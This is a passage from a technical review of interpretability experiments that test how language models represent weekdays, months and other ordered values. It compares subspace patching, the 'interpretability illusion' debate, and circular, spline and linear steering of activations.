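Gurnee and colleagues consider this less of a risk for character counts, because the subspace is in use on nearly all tokens and a second feature there would be subject to constant interference. Zeroing the subspace had little effect on tokens other than line breaks, which is consistent with their argument. The argument doesn't apply to weekdays, because most text doesn't mention a day and a model could use the same directions for something else the rest of the time.

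Dalili and Mahdavi measured how much the learned subspaces overlap among the 500 most active groups in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. For each pair of groups, they found the largest cosine between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The median was 0.131, and only 0.16% of pairs exceeded 0.5. Most of these pairs therefore overlap little, but the comparison doesn't cover features that the dictionary placed in the same group.

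The choice of operation can reduce the problem. If two prompts differ only in the day, other features have nearly the same values in both, so copying from one prompt to the other leaves those features almost unchanged. Substituting averages works in a similar way when the other features don't vary with the count. Zeroing doesn't help, because it removes the other features' values too.

### Success through a dormant direction

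A second objection is that replacing a subspace can change the answer even though the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this happens when a researcher copies along a single direction v of length 1:

x′ = x + (vᵀx_c − vᵀx)v

Copying the activation along v changes the answer only if the two inputs differ along v and later layers respond to v. But v can meet both conditions by being the sum of two unrelated directions: a disconnected direction, which varies between the inputs but doesn't affect later layers, and a dormant direction, which affects later layers but stays constant on natural inputs. The sum then varies because of the disconnected direction and affects the output because of the dormant one.

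Their example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden units (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every natural input. Copying the component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from input 5 into input 1 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5, but the change came through the dormant second unit.

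Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used the same task as Li and Subramani, in which a sentence gives two names and repeats one, and the model has to supply the other. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that signal to pick the other name. Earlier work had found no significant role for the layer-8 MLP, which lies between these two groups of heads.

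They searched that MLP's hidden units with distributed alignment search, a method that adjusts a direction until copying along it has the desired effect on the output. They measured what share of the model's preference for the correct name each copy removed. Copying all the hidden units gave −8%, meaning the preference became slightly stronger. Copying along the learned direction removed 46.7%. When they took out the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the figure fell to 13.5%.

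MLP hidden units are especially prone to this problem. GPT-2 Small reduces 3,072 of them to 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that subspaces of the activation passed between layers are less vulnerable, and Gurnee and colleagues replaced the character count in that activation.

The risk of activating a dormant direction also depends on how the researcher chooses the subspace. Principal components follow the variation among natural activations, and a dormant direction has almost none. In the three-unit network, the natural states lie along (1, 0, 1), so copying along that direction turns (1, 0, 1) into (5, 0, 5), which is also a natural state. Distributed alignment search carries more risk because it selects directions for their effect on the output.

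### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that these cases are discoveries about representations spread over several units.

They first argue that the test for an illusion also rejects a good explanation. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. Removing the part of its direction that does not affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that copying from 5 into 1 along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would class the third unit as an illusion.

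This calculation depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. A subspace copy uses a direction of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this calculation it makes the illusion smaller.

Even so, the test doesn't work on this network. The output is a single number that depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1). Removing the ignored part of any starting direction therefore leaves (0, 2, 1), and after rescaling, the disconnected and dormant combination also passes the test. The MLP in GPT-2 Small outputs 768 numbers, so the test can distinguish between directions there.

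Wu and colleagues also point out that natural activations can vary along directions that later layers don't use. For example, the natural line (1, 0, 1) includes the disconnected first unit. They are right, and the same is true of circles. A real change from Monday to Thursday may alter many coordinates that have no effect on later layers. A disconnected component alone is therefore not a reason to reject a subspace.

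Their third argument is that the effect is too small. Copying along a direction in the MLP changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the problems. They had seen success rates of about 85% in their work on Alpaca, so they interpret 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that such rates understate the effect, because several components contribute to the answer. If changing one component removes about half of the model's preference for its original answer, changing three such components would reverse the answer.

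The dispute is partly about whether the experiment is meant to control the answer or explain it. The learned direction is doubtful as an explanation, because copying the whole MLP suggests that this layer contributes almost nothing on natural inputs. The low success rate doesn't explain why one direction had a much larger effect than all the directions together.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

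Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how copying part of an activation can have a larger effect than copying all of it. If a researcher splits an activation into orthogonal parts, the effects of copying the parts add up to the effect of copying the whole, to first order (ignoring curvature in how the output responds). A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the other parts move the output in the opposite direction. In the GPT-2 experiment, the learned direction contributed 46.7% and the whole activation −8%, so the remaining directions must have contributed roughly −55%.

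They trace most of these excesses to the training objective. Distributed alignment search usually rewards a larger effect without limit, so it tends to pick directions whose effect is offset elsewhere in the activation. In the last activation before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, making the effect of replacing the whole input the target.

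The same pattern appears in a case that Makelov and colleagues present as a success. They tested the activation after layer 8, where the model does carry the position of the names. Copying the whole activation removed 123.6% of the preference for the correct name, which reversed the answer on average. Copying only along a direction trained for this effect removed 140.7%, and copying along a direction taken from the later heads' attention scores, without that training, removed 111.5%. A larger effect from one direction than from the whole activation therefore doesn't prove that the direction uses a dormant pathway, but it also isn't evidence that the direction isolates the concept better.

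For a circle or a character count, a practical check is to copy the entire activation at the same layer and tokens and compare the effect with that of copying only the subspace. Gurnee and colleagues did something close to this when they substituted the full averages as well as the six-dimensional version. If the subspace has a much larger effect than the full activation, the researcher should find out what the rest of the activation was cancelling. A small effect from the full activation can be misleading too, because the old value may still be available at another token, as it would have been at "also".

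## Moving the activation along the curve

Copying a subspace from a Thursday prompt sets the position on the circle to one that a real input produced. A researcher can instead calculate the new position by fitting a curve through the activations for the known days and moving the activation along it. This doesn't require a second prompt, and the researcher can stop anywhere between Monday and Thursday to see how the output changes.

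### Fitting the curve and changing the position

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Pick a layer and a token position, and run the model on prompts whose value is known. To fit a spline, average the activations for each value to get the centroids.
2. Keep only the leading principal components of the activations. Engels and colleagues keep 5 and Wurgaft and colleagues keep 64.
3. Fit a curve in this smaller space. Engels and colleagues fit a circle, while Wurgaft and colleagues fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that passes exactly through every centroid.
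4. Find the current coordinate. This is an angle for days and months, and a place in the order for sequences such as ages.
5. Change the coordinate to the new value.
6. Convert the new coordinate back into a point in activation space.
7. Either keep the rest of the activation as it was or replace it with an average.

On a perfect circle, steps 4 to 6 amount to a rotation:

x′ = x + R(Q − I)Rᵀ(x − m)

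The two columns of R span the plane of the circle, m is the circle's centre, I is the identity matrix and Q is the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates by the chosen angle. For a move of k days, the angle is 51.4° × k. The rotation doesn't change the part of the activation outside the plane or the distance from the centre.

Real rings are less regular. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, so rotating by 51.4° can miss the next day by about 8°, or a sixth of a day. A spline avoids this because it passes through the centroids wherever they are, but it resets the strength of the day to a typical value. Rotation turns a Monday at radius 1.2 into a Thursday at the same radius, while the spline turns it into a Thursday at about radius 1.

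Whether step 7 keeps or averages the rest of the activation changes what the experiment tests. If another part of the activation also carries "Monday", keeping the rest leaves the model with Thursday on the circle and Monday elsewhere. A weak effect could then mean the model uses the other copy. Averaging the rest removes that conflict, so a strong effect shows that the circle is enough to set the day. However, averaging also discards other information specific to the prompt, and the resulting combination may be one that no single prompt has produced.

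### What a straight line does instead

Rotating between two days on the unit circle keeps the radius at 1. The usual alternative, linear steering, moves in a straight line from one centroid to the other. Its radius at the halfway point is cos(φ/2), where φ is the angle between the days. This is 0.90 for neighbouring days, 0.62 for days two steps apart and 0.22 for days three steps apart, such as Monday and Thursday.

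An activation moving along the line from Monday to Thursday at constant speed also passes the days in between at an uneven pace. The table shows which day's direction is nearest at each point.

| Nearest day | Share of the straight line | Share of the rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 36% | 17% |
| Tuesday | 14% | 33% |
| Wednesday | 14% | 33% |
| Thursday | 36% | 17% |

Suppose a later layer scores each day by how well the activation lines up with it, as in the earlier example of clamping. At the halfway point, Tuesday and Wednesday score 0.20 each, and Monday and Thursday score 0.05 each. For comparison, an ordinary Monday activation scores 1.00 for Monday. Tuesday and Wednesday still score highest among the days, but by only 0.15, and an unrelated word with a constant score of 0.3 would score higher than all seven days.

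On the tiled circle, moving along this straight line is the same as turning the Monday latent down from 1 to 0 while turning the Thursday latent up from 0 to 1. Clamping the Thursday latent to 1 while leaving the Monday latent at 1 gives a point in the same direction as the halfway point, but at twice the radius. It also doubles any shared "this is a day" component, which linear steering leaves at its normal size.

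### Writing a new day or month into the circle

Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", each after a short introductory sentence. They tested 49 weekday problems and 144 month problems. Llama 3 8B solved 143 of the month problems and Mistral 7B solved 125, and both models did better on months than on weekdays. Neither model exceeded trivial performance when the same arithmetic was written as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", so the experiments concern calendar questions, not modular addition in general.

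They intervened on the token that names the starting day or month. At each layer they took the five leading principal components and trained a "circular probe", a linear map from those five numbers to two. Training brings the output for each prompt as close as possible to that day's place on a unit circle:

c(day) = (cos(2π × day/7), sin(2π × day/7))

For months, 12 replaces 7. To write in a new day, they then set the activation to

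x′ = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c − PWx̄)

where x̄ is the average activation over all the task's prompts, the rows of W are the five principal components, P is the probe, P⁺ is its pseudoinverse (which turns a point on the circle back into five coordinates) and c is the new day's place on the circle. (Their printed formula leaves out the PW before the last x̄, without which the dimensions don't match.)

This formula replaces the whole original activation, setting the position on the circle to the new day and everything else to its average. Engels and colleagues chose this because the model might also represent the day in other directions, which could interfere with the new value. The procedure uses only the new day's label, with no activation copied from a prompt about that day. If the model answers for the new day, two coordinates and an average were enough to specify the starting day.

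The experiment covered every alternative day or month for every prompt, which makes 294 weekday runs and 1,584 month runs per layer. The outcome was the score (logit) of the original answer minus the score of the answer implied by the new day or month. A negative number means the model now scores the new answer higher.

If an intervention only deleted the day, the model would give the same answer whichever day it started from. Since each answer appears equally often as the original and as the target, the differences would average to zero. A clearly negative average therefore requires the model to respond to the new day, since damage to the old one alone can't produce it.

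Engels and colleagues compared the circle with three other replacements at the same token:

- copying the five principal components from a prompt about the new day and leaving the rest unchanged;
- copying the whole activation from that prompt;
- replacing the whole activation with the task average.

In the early layers, writing to the circle worked almost as well as copying the whole activation, especially for weekdays. It usually worked better than copying the five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where separate patching experiments show the model copying the day to the last token, so changing the day at its original token after that is too late to affect the output.

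Surprisingly, two dimensions do better than five that contain them. This is probably because copying the five components leaves information about the old day in the rest of the activation, while the circular method averages the rest out. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the circle represents the day more completely than the five components do. To test that, a researcher could treat the rest of the activation the same way in both methods, either by averaging it out or by keeping it. The comparison with the whole activation is easier to interpret, because neither method leaves information about the old day at that token.

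### Taking the plane from a dictionary

A probe trained on known days could find a plane that works for the intervention but is mostly unrelated to the model's own features. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the weekday test on Mistral 7B with a plane from a sparse autoencoder. They had grouped the latents at layer 8 by how similar their decoder directions were, and one group reconstructed the days as a circle. They fitted a circle to the weekday activations within that group's plane and used it as before.

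| Source of the plane | Average score difference at layer 8 | Average score difference at layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe trained on layer 8 activations | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Group of layer 8 latents | −2.01 | −2.32 |

A difference of −2.58 corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer, and −2.01 to about 7 to 1. The dictionary's plane did slightly worse than the ordinary probe at the layer the plane came from, and much better two layers earlier. At that earlier layer, the probe scored about zero, which is what deleting the day would give.

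A dictionary that splits the circle among many latents can still be useful for testing it. The researcher uses the group of latents to identify the plane, then moves the activation within that plane without setting any latent's strength. Engels and colleagues suggest that the dictionary's feature may be truer than the probe's, or at least more robust. The probe was trained on only a few dozen distinct prompts, so it may also just have picked up details specific to layer 8.

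### Sweeping the whole plane

Engels and colleagues also tested points off the circle. At layer 5 of Mistral 7B, they tried 100 angles at each of 21 radii from 0 to 2 and recorded which day scored highest as the answer. Changing the radius generally affected the answer much less than changing the angle, which implies that the model uses the angle to determine the starting day.

This is the closest existing evidence on how clamping a latent would change the model's answer, because clamping moves the activation through the same plane. If the angle determines the answer, clamping the Thursday latent to 1 on a Monday input should make the model treat the day as Tuesday or Wednesday, and clamping it to 3 should make the model treat it as Thursday. Clamping to 3 gives a radius slightly beyond the range of the sweep.

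The sweep is also evidence about whether an unusual radius is harmful. If later layers mostly use the angle, doubling the radius at layer 5 is one of the harmless displacements described earlier, at least for the choice of day. But the highest score alone doesn't show how confident the model was, or whether it would have answered with a day at all. And the sweep kept the rest of the activation at its average, which clamping doesn't do.

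### Following a spline through the answers

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the whole path between two values instead of only its end. They used Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks: weekdays, months, letters ("starting at letter M, we increment by two") and ages ("Bob is 5 years older than Alice"). They intervened at the last token in layer 28 of 32.

Each centroid averages over prompts with the same answer, so this curve represents the day the model is about to answer with. Engels and colleagues instead changed the day the question starts from. This difference matters for circuits because the model has largely finished the calculation by layer 28.

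For each pair of values they placed 50 points along the spline and 50 along the straight line between the centroids. They inserted each point into the same 16 prompts and averaged the resulting output probabilities. In symbols, the paths are

straight line: (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curve: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

where h₀ and h₁ are the centroids, u₀ and u₁ are their coordinates on the curve, s turns a coordinate into an activation, and t runs from 0 to 1.

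Along the curve, the probability moved steadily from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". In some cases, unrelated words became more likely near the middle of the line than any single day, month, letter or age. The flat circle explains why an unrelated word could be the most likely there, but it predicts that the middle days would appear briefly instead of being skipped. The skipping must come from the model's actual curve, which can bend through 64 dimensions, or from how later layers process it.

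The two interventions also replaced different amounts of the activation. Curve steering changed the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while linear steering replaced the entire activation with a point between two averages. Some of the difference in the outputs could therefore come from losing the rest of the prompt's activation rather than from the shape of the path. Steering linearly within the same 64 components would remove this problem.

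### Measuring how natural the outputs are

To measure the difference, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted another curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. They averaged the outputs for each correct answer, took the square root of each probability, and drew a spline through the results. Taking square roots makes the straight-line distances between points correspond to Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

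They then measured how far each steered output p lay from the nearest point q on this output curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

d(p, q) = −log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

The sum inside the logarithm is the overlap between the two distributions. It is 1 when they are identical, which gives a distance of 0. Suppose a natural output gives Friday 80% and Thursday and Saturday 10% each. A steered output of 60%, 20% and 20% for the same days is 0.02 away from it. One that splits its probability equally between Friday and Monday is 0.46 away.

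The "energy" of a path is the sum of these distances over its 50 points. Dividing by 50 and undoing the logarithm gives the typical overlap with the output curve, which is easier to interpret.

| Task | Energy along the curve | Energy along the line | Typical overlap, curve | Typical overlap, line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 99.3% | 97.8% |
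| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 95.3% | 87.0% |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 90.1% | 76.4% |

The curve does better than the straight line by a factor of about 2.8 on average, and the difference is statistically clear on every task. For weekdays and months, though, the straight line also stays close to the output curve most of the time. Even if a fifth of the line's points accounted for all the weekday energy, the overlap at those points would still be about 91%. The gap is much larger for letters and ages.

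The energy doesn't penalize a path for skipping days, which may explain the small weekday numbers. It compares each output with the nearest point on the output curve, wherever that point is. A path that stayed on Monday and then jumped straight to Thursday would have almost no energy, because nearly all its outputs would be close to the curve. The evidence that curve steering visits the days in order therefore comes from the plotted probabilities, not the energy.

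Treating the output curve as the standard of naturalness has a deeper problem. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the curve through seven averages, so its shape between Tuesday and Wednesday comes from interpolation, as the activation curve's does. Some ordinary outputs also lie far from it. For example, a sentence about a shop that closes twice a week could make Monday and Thursday equally likely, and that output would be scored as unnatural. Low energy therefore means that an output resembles the model's answers to these questions, or a smooth blend of them.

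Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, give a reason not to treat the lowest-energy path as the model's own curve. They trained a small network to map activations to coordinates so that the distance between two activations' coordinates matches the distance between the outputs they produce. They then searched for the shortest paths under that distance, without fitting a curve through centroids. On the same four tasks, with the instruction-tuned version of the model, these paths beat the line and the spline by a factor of 12 on weekdays and 2.4 on months, but did worse on letters and ages.

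Their comparison is uneven too, as they point out, because their method replaces the whole activation while the line and spline change only 64 components. Their network also learned from output distances, which are close to what the energy measures. But the spline isn't the only path with natural-looking outputs, and for weekdays it isn't the best.

### From natural outputs back to the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested the converse, whether natural outputs require the activation to follow the curve. They chose 20 points along the output curve, for example from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for a path of activations that would produce those outputs. They started from the straight line between the centroids and adjusted the activations along the first 32 principal components until the outputs matched the chosen points as closely as possible.

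They scored the result with an R², which is 1 if every point of the optimised path lies on the activation curve. As a baseline, they scored the straight line the same way.

| Task | R² of the optimised path | R² of the straight line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The optimised paths bent towards the activation curve on all four tasks, even though the search was given nothing about the curve except its two ends. The result is more convincing because the search started from the straight line, where a weak optimiser would have stayed. This is probably the strongest evidence in the paper that the curve's shape matters to the model's last few layers.

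However, the score can overstate how closely the optimised path follows the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues first projected both paths onto the directions that hold 99% of the variation in the curve, so the score excludes any movement of the optimised path outside those directions. Each point also only had to be near some part of the curve, so the score doesn't measure whether the path moves along it at the right pace.

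Natural outputs may not guarantee natural activations. For months, letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues added a small penalty on activations of unusual length to stop the search from drifting into what they call a "high-norm shortcut". Presumably, activations of the wrong length could also produce the right outputs. They didn't need the penalty for weekdays, so the match with the curve is cleaner evidence there.

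They also compared distances without intervening. For weekdays, the distance between two points along the activation curve correlated at 0.99 with the distance between the corresponding points along the output curve. For ages, the correlation was 0.999, compared with 0.36 when they measured the activation distance in a straight line. These correlations agree with the steering results, but many of the weekday points are interpolated.

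### More than one coordinate

Some concepts need a surface instead of a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned ordinary words such as "film" and "rain" to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid, one word per square. They walked at random between neighbouring squares to produce long lists of words, which they gave to Llama 3.1 8B. The model learned from these lists which words were neighbours. The researchers then fitted a surface through the 25 centroids and found that they could move the model's position along one axis of the grid while barely changing its position along the other. Moving the activation along a straight line instead made the predictions jump between the two ends.

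A second coordinate can also represent confidence. In tests of the larger Llama 3.1 70B with steps of up to 20 days, the centroids grouped by step size formed a stack of rings, like a bent cylinder. For the first three groups, moving around a ring changed the day in the usual order, and the answers were less certain on the rings for larger steps. A researcher who fits a single ring to all these prompts would average over different levels of confidence.

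Wurgaft and colleagues report a similar pattern in a model that predicts frames of a simple driving game. Moving the activation in a straight line between two positions of the car produced blurred frames, while moving it along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. The blurred frames are good evidence. The numerical match is weaker evidence, because they computed the "output" probabilities for the car's position from distances between activations and centroids, so the two curves were bound to agree closely.

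### Curves of belief about a mean

*The Shape of Beliefs* extends the comparison to a truly continuous quantity. Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's prediction for the next one closely matched that distribution. The activations then depended on the mean and the standard deviation. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a smooth, bent curve.

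Suppose the model has seen numbers with a mean of 300, and the researcher wants it to predict numbers around 500 with the same spread. Linear steering takes the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300, and adds half of it. This raised the mean to 500 but made the predictions much more spread out. Moving along a spline through the centroids also raised the mean to 500, but kept the standard deviation closer to 100.

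Going halfway doesn't by itself widen the spread. If the model's outputs were exactly normal and its scores were a linear function of the activation, the halfway point would average the two sets of log-probabilities. Averaging two normal distributions in this way, with means of 300 and 700 and standard deviations of 100, would give a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of exactly 100. The wider spread must come from the model's departures from these assumptions, for example in how it scores numbers far from the mean.

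The model's predictions can also widen without steering, when the evidence changes. Sarfati and colleagues fed the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, followed by numbers with a mean of 700. The mean of its predictions changed quickly, but their spread grew after the switch and took about 300 more numbers to settle. Linear steering failed as a method of control because it changed the spread along with the mean, but the wide output alone doesn't show that the activation left the region that natural activations occupy.

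They also tried steering with linear probes, each trained to detect a particular mean. Steering along the difference between the probes for 700 and 300 distorted the spread again. Changing the direction gradually, by blending the probes for nearby means, kept the spread roughly constant between 300 and 500. This suggests that the benefit comes from changing direction during steering, whether the directions come from centroids or probes.

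Sarfati and colleagues fitted one curve for the mean and another for the standard deviation, then tried to predict the activation for any combination of the two by adding the two displacements. The predictions missed the true centroids, so a curve for the mean fitted at one standard deviation would not have quite the right shape at another. Similarly, a ring fitted to weekdays in arithmetic questions might not fit weekdays in a diary entry.

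### Comparing the curve with a clamped latent

All of these experiments compare the curve with a straight line between centroids. None includes a clamped latent, so the weekday result, 0.34 against 0.93, does not directly show how a clamp would score. A clamp starts from the prompt's own activation, leaves the old day's latent on, and moves along a decoder direction that may not point at any centroid. On the simplified circle, it ends twice as far from the center as the straight line's halfway point, which could make its outputs more definite or more wrong.

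A fair comparison would start every intervention from the same activation, keep the same remainder, and target the same day. It should also match either the distance moved or the final radius, because a clamp at 3 and a rotation differ in both strength and direction. Without that control, the researcher can't tell whether the rotation did better because it stayed on the circle or because it removed the old day.

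### The need for known, ordered values

To fit a curve, the researcher must know what the values are and how they are arranged. Oozeer and colleagues note that the spline method needs prompts labelled with their values, an order for the centroids, and a decision about whether the curve is closed. All three are obvious for days of the week. For weekdays and months, Wurgaft and colleagues could also read the order from the activations, because the centroids formed a loop in the two leading components.

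The method of Oozeer and colleagues doesn't need the labels or the order, but it still requires a list of the relevant output words, such as the seven days. This works when the concept is also the answer, but it wouldn't help with an intermediate quantity that the model never prints, such as the character count. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge the same restriction and name refusal and sycophancy as concepts whose geometry would be harder to infer from outputs.

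Since clamping needs no labels, a researcher can use it first to decide whether fitting a curve is worth the effort.

### Controlling the answer without finding the circuit

As with other successful insertions, a smooth change in the output doesn't show which parts of the model use the curve on an ordinary prompt. This is a particular problem for experiments at layer 28, where only a few layers remain and the model has almost finished computing the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues say all their experiments manipulate the output directly, and they leave intermediate quantities to future work. Gupta and colleagues dispute whether the points between the days have any meaning in the model, which affects how to interpret the smoothness.

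The experiments by Engels and colleagues are more informative about the circuit because they change an input to the calculation. They show that the starting day's token is the place to intervene until about layer 15, and that later layers can get the day from two coordinates of the activation there. But the rest of the activation was set to its average, so the model had no other source for the day at that token. On a normal prompt, it might use a different source.

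A researcher could connect the curve to a circuit by predicting an intermediate step and checking it. In Feucht and colleagues' account of "six months after August", layer 18 produces the sum 14, which later layers turn into February. If so, rotating the activation at the August token to September should change the sum in layer 18 to 15 and the answer to March. Holding the sum at 14 during the rotation should return the answer to February. If the answer still changed to March, the rotation would be affecting it through another path.

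## Does the fitted curve match what the model uses?

The spline through the seven weekday centroids is interpolated between the days, so a path along it from Monday to Thursday may pass through points that don't correspond to any input. Gupta and colleagues use the name "continuous manifold assumption" for the belief that every point on such a curve represents a meaningful value. They tested it on the weekday ring, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle.

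### Sensitivity around the ring

Natural activations often sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on the model's output, with sharp boundaries between them. If the ring joins seven separate states, one for each day, small steps along it should therefore have little effect near each day and a large effect in between. If the ring is continuous, equal steps should have roughly equal effects.

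Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days into 20 templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved the day token's activation around the spline at layer 2, then measured the change at the final full stop. They avoided calendar questions at first because the seven day names get 74% of the next-token probability there, compared with 2% in the sentences, and this could force the model into seven distinct responses.

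The response changed in steps, little near each day and rapidly in between. They also measured sensitivity directly with the Jacobian, which lists how much each number at layer 28 changes for a tiny change in each number at layer 2. Sensitivity had a low point at each of the seven days, and these low regions stretched outwards like the spokes of a wheel. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference.

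| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction unrelated to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large ratios are all for movement along the ring. A model that distinguishes Monday from Tuesday has to change its response somewhere between them, and the ratio of 3.71 shows that the change in Llama is concentrated near the middle. If the activations there were off-manifold, they would probably also be more sensitive to movement in unrelated directions, but for those directions the ratio is only 1.09 in Llama and 1.00 in GPT-2 XL. The steps are clear, but they are weak evidence that the activations between days are off-manifold.

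The steps might also come from the vocabulary, which has names for seven days and nothing in between. Gupta and colleagues therefore removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output distribution. The effect shrank substantially, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens whose scores changed most regularly, seven times per trip around the ring, were unrelated to weekdays.

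In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), activations assembled from autoencoder latents lacked the plateaus that surround real activations. This gives some support to treating low sensitivity as a sign that an activation is natural, but the results of Finlayson and colleagues, described earlier, are evidence against it.

### Why the intervention layer matters

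Wurgaft and colleagues saw smooth transitions when they followed their spline at layer 28. Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same calendar questions and found steps when they steered at layer 2 but a smooth change at layer 28.

The two interventions also act on different tokens. The layer 2 intervention changes the starting day at that day's token, and the layer 28 intervention changes the answer at the last token. Using one token for both isn't practical. Steering the day's token produces the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22. Steering the last token doesn't work until layer 18, and its success rate reaches 83% by layer 31.

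A cleaner comparison is to always intervene at layer 2 and measure the result at successive layers. The contrast between days and gaps grew with depth, so the layers between the intervention and the measurement gradually turn equal movements along the curve into steps.

A smooth response near the output is weak evidence of a continuous representation. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the last layers compute each answer's score as a linear function of the activation. Moving the activation steadily from Monday to Tuesday then changes the gap between the scores at a steady rate, so the probability shifts smoothly from one day to the other even if no natural activation lies between them. A stepped response is also ambiguous, because layer 2 could hold a continuous quantity that later layers round to the nearest day. Looking for real inputs that produce in-between activations is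 more informative.

The steps can also cause a false negative in a circuit test. A researcher who moves the layer 2 activation a third of the way from Monday to Tuesday may see almost no effect and conclude that the model ignores the circle. Moving it all the way to Tuesday avoids this mistake.

### Time of day

The most obvious value between Monday and Tuesday is a time, such as late on Monday night. Engels and colleagues looked for this in Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early phrases lay slightly towards Sunday and the late ones slightly towards Tuesday. The researchers took this as evidence that the circle represents time as continuous.

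Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in Llama with explicit clock times, using the template "It was {time} on {day}." They found the same shifts, but the largest was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the full ring represented one week evenly, 6.3° would be only about three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

The model does represent the hour, but almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday ring. The direction of greatest variation in these activations mostly tracked the hour and was at 88° to that plane. When the activations were averaged for each hour, 99.8% of the variation among those averages lay outside the plane.

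They then tested whether the small shift within the plane changes the time of day the model predicts. They used 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time. If the ring encodes time, steering halfway to a neighbouring day should move the prediction by about 12 hours, but the prediction moved by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.

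The comparison direction was the difference between late and early activations, with the part that runs along the ring removed. Steering by the same distance in this direction shifted the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, while a random direction had almost no effect. The test could therefore detect a change in the predicted time, which makes the null result for the ring much more convincing.

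### Weekdays in ordinary text

Gupta and colleagues also searched more broadly, in case the stretches of the ring between days encode something other than time. They collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and examined the other 32,799 at layer 28.

At first the activations seemed to fill the plane, because those for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 ring radii, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. Replacing the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days gave seven activations per excerpt. Subtracting their average from each one reduced the scatter to 0.23, and the activations formed seven clusters. The preceding text therefore mostly shifts all seven days together, without rotating the ring.

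Whether the gaps are empty depends on how later layers read the ring. A Monday in one context can land where a Tuesday lies in another, so natural activations do fall between the average positions of the days. The gaps appear only when each activation is measured relative to the centre of the ring in its own context. A later layer that did not adjust for context could not reliably distinguish some Mondays from Tuesdays.

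Judging from the two scatter figures, the context typically shifts the ring by about 0.6 radii. An on-curve intervention that rotates an activation about a fixed centre would rotate this shift too. A three-day move would then miss its target by about 1.2 radii, which is more than the distance between neighbouring days. Subtracting the Monday centroid and adding the Thursday centroid leaves the shift unchanged. Rotating about a centre computed for each context would also work, but it requires running all seven variants of the prompt first.

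These measurements come from the day's own token at layer 28. By that layer, steering the token no longer changes the answer to calendar questions, so the shift could be a different size in the earlier layers where steering still affects the answer.

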